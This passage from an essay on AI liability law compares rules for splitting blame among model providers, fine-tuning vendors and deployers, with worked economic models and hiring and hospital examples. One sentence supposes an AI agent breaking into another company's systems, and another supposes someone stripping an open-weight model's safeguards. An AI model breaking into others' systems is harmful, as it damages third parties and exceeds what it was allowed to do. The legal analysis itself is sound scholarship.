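*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) gives two US models for a compensation fund. A tax on every vaccine dose pays for vaccine injuries, and nuclear operators must contribute to pooled insurance. About 60% of the vaccine fund's awards are settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury. Paying without that finding suits harms whose cause is hard to prove. But if every company pays the same rate, a careless one saves money at the expense of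 the others, so Hilbert treats such funds as a complement to fault-based liability.

### Liability for changing what a model can do

The control rule needs a way to decide when control has passed from one company to another. Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, argues that the law wrongly treats fine-tuning as an ordinary use of a model. Fine-tuning changes how the model behaves, what risks it poses and which uses it suits. Zhang calls this "capability reconfiguration" and proposes a form of liability with five elements:

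- responsibility based on control over the model's capabilities;
- a duty of care throughout the fine-tuning process;
- separate liability for the data;
- an objective test of whether new capabilities were foreseeable;
- duties to disclose risks and keep records.

This would apply to the hiring vendor, which is far below the Commission's one-third threshold. Zhang identifies "bias compounding" as one of the risks, and the term also describes how the two penalties added up against the applicant.

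The foreseeability test would be the hardest part to apply, because Domingues and colleagues' experiments showed that a vendor cannot reliably predict the effect of fine-tuning from the data used. A court could instead ask whether the vendor tested the modified model as a careful company would. The vendor would then have to show what it had tested, so the duty to keep records would be essential.

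### Layers of intent

Hilbert's starting point is that people choose what every machine-learning system optimises for, which data it learns from and where it operates. Nobody may have intended a particular harmful output, but each of these choices made some kinds of output more likely. Hilbert sorts them into five layers:

| Layer | Choice | In the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | What the system optimises for | Model provider; vendor for the scoring |
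| 1 | Training data and methods | Model provider; vendor for the fine-tuning |
| 2 | Where and how to deploy the system, and with what safeguards | Vendor and employer |
| 3 | Instructions and inputs in use | Employer |
| 4 | Monitoring and correction afterwards | Employer, and the vendor if it monitors the tool |

The last column applies the framework, which has no separate layer for fine-tuning. At each layer, a court would then ask whether the choice is attributable to this party, whether it caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and what share the party should bear. A party whose choice was aimed more specifically at the harmful output bears more responsibility. For instance, the maker of a loaded die is more responsible for the number that comes up than the maker of a fair one.

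The framework is useful as a checklist because it prevents a company from blaming the unpredictability of its own model, but it is less useful for dividing the applicant's loss. Neither the model provider nor the vendor intended to penalise gaps in CVs, and the framework has no formula for comparing two unintended faults. Hilbert acknowledges that proving each party's contribution is difficult when several companies train, modify and deploy a model.

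To deal with this, Hilbert proposes borrowing from Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up polluted sites. Each contributor is liable unless it shows otherwise. In practice, US courts often hold one polluter liable for the entire clean-up unless it proves that the harm can reasonably be divided. Applied to hiring, the applicant would have to show that the companies' parts together produced her rejection. The companies, which hold the models and logs, would each have to prove that their part made no difference or only a limited one. If even they could not separate the two penalties, they would share the loss.

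Reversing the burden of proof could also make companies liable when they did nothing wrong. A polluter usually has some record of what it dumped, but a model provider may have no record of how a vendor used a downloaded copy. The applicant should therefore have to show at least that the tool used the provider's model and that it treated her unfairly.

### When looking for risks creates evidence

If liability depends on what a company knew, a company that investigates its model takes a legal risk. Suppose the vendor tests its tool, finds the 5-point penalty and doesn't fix it. The test report will then be the applicant's best evidence. If the vendor never runs the test, she has to prove that a careful vendor would have run it and found the penalty.

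In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan sees a serious defect in relying on lawsuits. Developers of the most advanced models are often the only ones able to discover new risks, but the prospect of liability gives them a reason not to investigate or disclose them. Ramakrishnan argues that no change to the liability rules can adequately solve this, and that government bodies or neutral experts must have the power to check, before any harm occurs, that developers are investigating properly.

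The predicted effect is plausible, but its size is unknown. Liability also gives companies a reason to find faults before someone sues, and a company that tests its tool and fixes the faults it finds is better off on both counts. The problem is worst for risks that are cheap to find and expensive to fix.

Despite this criticism, Ramakrishnan wants negligence to remain the main basis of liability for foundation models in US law, because it is flexible and takes account of a model's benefits to others. To make it easier to use, Ramakrishnan would have courts allow claims for economic or emotional harm when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. Courts would also let a case go to the jury without further proof of carelessness if the model did something closely resembling a crime or clearly failed to meet legitimate expectations of safety. An agent that broke into another company's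 systems would clearly qualify, while a mild bias against CV gaps probably would not.

### How a rule for one company changes another's effort

A rule aimed at one company can also change how much its suppliers or customers invest in safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this with a foundation-model provider and one specialist that adapts the provider's model. A regulator first announces minimum safety levels. The companies agree how to split the revenue, the provider invests in safety, and the specialist then invests further. In the simplest version, safer products earn more, and each extra unit of safety costs more than the last.

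With all costs and revenue per unit set to 1, and revenue split equally, the formulas are:

final safety = provider's effort + specialist's effort

each company's profit = ½ × final safety − (its own effort)²

Without regulation, each company contributes 0.25, the point at which a little more effort would cost as much as it earns, and final safety is 0.50. If the law requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.40, which the product already exceeds, the provider can contribute nothing, because the specialist must then supply the full 0.40 itself and still makes a small profit. The provider earns more than before, and final safety falls to 0.40.

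| Minimum safety required | Provider's effort | Specialist's effort | Final safety | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.40 from the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.2000 | 0.0400 |
| 0.49 from the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.2450 | 0.0049 |
| 0.50 from the provider, 1.00 from the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

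With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 on the specialist alone reduces safety. Below 0.375, the provider earns more by continuing to invest. From 0.50 upwards, the rule cannot reduce safety because it requires at least the old level. Laufer and colleagues also consider a minimum of 0.49 when the companies can renegotiate the split. The provider then takes almost 88% of the revenue and contributes 0.245, while the specialist makes no profit. Safety still falls to 0.49. They prove that, in this version of the model, at least one weak rule will reduce safety whenever both companies receive part of the revenue.

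In the last row of the table, both companies earn more than they would without regulation. They could not reach this result by informal agreement, because once the provider had contributed 0.50, the specialist would earn 0.3125 by adding only 0.25. The provider would be left with 0.125 and so would not contribute 0.50. Regulating both companies makes their promises credible.

In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares regulating only specialists to making restaurants inspect every ingredient while leaving large food suppliers unregulated. The suppliers may then relax their own checks. Laufer also cautions that the model does not measure any existing law or show whether liability, audits or taxes would work best. The AI Act regulates both layers, but it will require much more of the hiring vendor than of most model providers. It is unclear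 whether this imbalance is large enough to backfire.

#### A model in which weak rules do not backfire

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a different result in a model with one provider and several competing firms, where a minimum safety level for the firms never reduces anyone's investment. The firms bear the cost of accidents, which become rarer as the provider and the firms collect more safety data. The provider invests first and then negotiates its fees.

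Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simplified costs and to the lack of competing firms in their model. The formulas suggest a more specific reason, which is that Tsoy's firms aim for a fixed total. If a firm wants safety data worth 100 units and the provider's data is worth 40, the firm adds 60; if the provider cuts its contribution to 10, the firm adds 90. A weak rule therefore gives the provider no new opportunity to shift work to the firm, which would have made up the shortfall anyway. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the specialist adds 0.25 whatever the provider does, unless the law requires more. Tsoy's assumption seems better for faults that a firm can fix with more of its own data, and Laufer's for faults that become steadily harder to correct downstream.

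Tsoy also argues that if the law moves part of the existing accident costs from the firms to the provider, safety investment and profits stay the same, because the provider raises its fees to cover its new costs. This assumes that the companies can bargain over both fees and safety, which a small vendor that has to accept standard terms cannot do.

A third model, in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025), concerns consumers' gains rather than accidents. Two firms pay one provider to fine-tune its model on their data and then compete for customers. Policies that intensify price competition lower prices but also make fine-tuning less profitable, so the firms do less of it and quality suffers. Consumers benefit from these policies only if computing or preparing data is expensive. Subsidies for computing help consumers only when those costs are low. Encouraging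 competition on quality always helps consumers in this model, though it reduces the two firms' profits. As in Laufer's model, a policy aimed at one layer can have an unwanted effect because of how companies elsewhere in the chain respond.

#### What the models leave out

None of these models includes an injured person who decides whether to sue. Suppose a fault in the hiring tool causes €1 million of harm a year and would cost €300,000 to fix. If every harmed applicant could prove a claim, the vendor would fix the fault. If only one in ten could, the vendor would expect to pay €100,000 and would save money by not fixing it. Most rejected applicants never learn that software lowered their scores, so the real proportion could be much smaller.

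The models also assume that companies comply with the rules. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and excludes catastrophic risks. None of the three models covers a company that goes bankrupt before paying its victims or a modifier that nobody can identify, although both matter a great deal when choosing between liability rules.

### Three difficult cases

The rules are most likely to fail in three cases. In the first, an unknown person alters an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, and the altered version harms someone. In the second, the deployer is bankrupt. In the third, two faults that would be harmless on their own combine to cause harm, like the 3-point and 5-point penalties.

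| Rule | Unknown modifier | Bankrupt deployer | Two faults that combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Fails if only the modifier was at fault | The injured person loses the deployer's share | Unclear if no company controlled both faults |
| Fixed role | Works if a known company supplied the finished system | Works if the role belongs to a solvent company | Works, because the system provider answers for the whole |
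| Deployer first | Works if a known organisation used the model | Fails without insurance | Pays the injured person, but the deployer cannot correct the tool |
| Model provider first | Works, but the provider may pay for a change it could not prevent | Works if the provider can pay | Works, but the provider could not test the combination |
| Joint | Works if another known company is also liable | Works if another solvent company is also liable | Works if the law treats both companies as liable |
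| Common fund | Works | Works | Works |

#### An altered open-weight model

Suppose someone removes the safeguards from a model and publishes the result under a false name, and a clinic builds an advice service on it. The clinic chose a model of unknown origin, so it is reasonable to make the clinic pay. Hilbert would similarly reduce the original developer's liability when someone else removes the model's safeguards, and increase the liability of the deployer or user. Hilbert argues that, with adequate warnings, this could protect people without discouraging companies from publishing open models.

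The case is harder if the unknown person uses the altered model to commit fraud. The victims then have no clinic to sue, and only the model provider or a fund could pay them. Making the provider pay would compensate the victims, but it might lead companies to stop releasing open-weight models, including those that many people use harmlessly. A fund avoids placing the whole loss on one provider, though the person who removed the safeguards would contribute nothing to it. Another concern is that, in Tsoy's model, firms that rely on an open-weight model generally end up with less total safety investment because they do not benefit from a provider's continuing work.

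#### A bankrupt deployer

Suppose a court finds the hospital 50%, the vendor 40% and the model provider 10% responsible for a patient's €300,000 loss, and the hospital is bankrupt. If each company pays only its own share, the patient receives €150,000. Under joint liability, he receives the full amount, but the two solvent companies have to cover the hospital's share.

US courts usually divide such a shortfall in proportion to fault, according to Nguyen and colleagues. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, two solvent defendants with shares of 10% and 40% ended up liable for 20% and 80%. Under that method, the model provider would pay €60,000 and the vendor €240,000. An injured person who was partly at fault may also have to bear part of the shortfall. In *Ambriz v. Kress*, a driver who was 20% at fault bore twice as much of the shortfall as a defendant who was 10% at fault.

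The vendor could have required the hospital to carry insurance, whereas the patient had no way to check the hospital's finances before his diagnosis. This supports doubling the vendor's share when the hospital fails, though doing so may seem harsh.

#### Two faults that combine

Both penalties caused the applicant's rejection, since correcting either would have got her an interview. It is harder to tell whether either company was careless. The model provider may have tested for bias and reasonably decided that a 3-point effect was too small to matter.

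Assigning responsibility by fixed role solves this best, because the vendor put the parts together and could test the result. Joint liability helps only once the law has decided that both companies are liable. Hilbert would apply it when the companies' contributions cannot be separated, but only if the provider contributed to a foreseeable kind of harm. A provider can foresee that a vendor's data will contain biases similar to the model's, so if it knows of a small bias, it should at least tell its customers.

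### Which contributions come to light

A rule can compensate the patient in all three cases without revealing the fault. The common fund is the clearest example. If it pays without finding a cause, nobody learns whether the fault lay in the photographs or the foundation model, and the tool may keep missing melanomas. The fund could reduce this problem by passing its claims data to the authorities, who might notice that many claims involve the same tool.

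Joint liability also lets the injured person win without tracing every contribution, as Kočner did. The companies then have a reason to trace the fault themselves, since the result decides who pays, but they may do so in a confidential settlement. The same happens if the deployer or the model provider is held liable first and then seeks recourse.

The control rule does the most to make contributions traceable, because the court must find out who controlled what to decide the case. Ordinarily, however, the injured person has to prove this, despite having the least information. Zhang's duties to keep records and disclose risks would help, as would Hilbert's reversed burden of proof. Assigning responsibility by fixed role makes one company easy to identify but gives it little reason to reveal its suppliers.

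None of the six rules guarantees that a contribution can also be challenged. Damages may persuade a vendor to fix its tool, but the vendor can pay and leave the tool unchanged. The applicant would need a separate right to have someone examine the penalty and order its removal.

### What contracts can and cannot change

Whatever rule the law adopts, companies can redistribute much of the cost among themselves. They can use liability caps, which limit what one company owes another, and indemnities, which are promises to cover another company's losses, for example if a patient sues it.

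Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability*, a law firm's guide to contracts for work that vendors produce with AI, reports that the market has not settled on one approach to liability. Vendors argue that AI output is uncertain and depends on what the customer supplies, and that their fees are too small to justify unlimited liability. Customers reply that the vendor chose to use AI and can test the result. The guide recommends dividing the risk by control, so that the vendor is responsible for the quality of what it delivers, and the customer for its own data, later modifications, use outside the agreed purpose and any human review it promised but did not carry out. A general cap limits liability for ordinary defects, and higher caps can apply to risks such as data protection breaches.

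If an employer and a hiring vendor adopted these terms and the employer failed to check rejections as it had promised, it might recover nothing from the vendor. The terms would not affect a rejected applicant's claim against either of them.

Contractual liability caps can override the shares that a court would otherwise assign. Suppose the vendor pays the patient €300,000, and the model provider would normally owe the vendor a third of that. If their contract validly caps the provider's liability at one year's fees, or €40,000, the vendor recovers €40,000 instead of €100,000 and bears the other €260,000. If the vendor has also promised to indemnify the provider, the vendor may have to bear the full €300,000, even if the patient sued the provider.

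Nguyen and colleagues largely leave it to contracts to divide responsibility between a model's developer and the company that deploys it, because both are probably corporations that can negotiate. This reasoning is convincing for their example, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not for a small vendor.

The contract does not normally bind the patient because he never agreed to it, and the Product Liability Directive rules out such limits on his claim anyway. Terms can bind someone who accepted them directly, such as a chatbot's registered user. In October 2024 a US court paused *Battle v. Microsoft*, a claim over the Bing chatbot, so that it could go to arbitration.

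Contracts can still affect the patient indirectly, because a vendor left with €260,000 of the loss may go bankrupt before it has paid everyone its tool has harmed. The legal rule therefore matters even if companies can shift the final cost. When the vendor goes bankrupt, the patient loses money if only the vendor is liable, but the model provider does if it is liable to the patient and relies on the vendor's indemnity.
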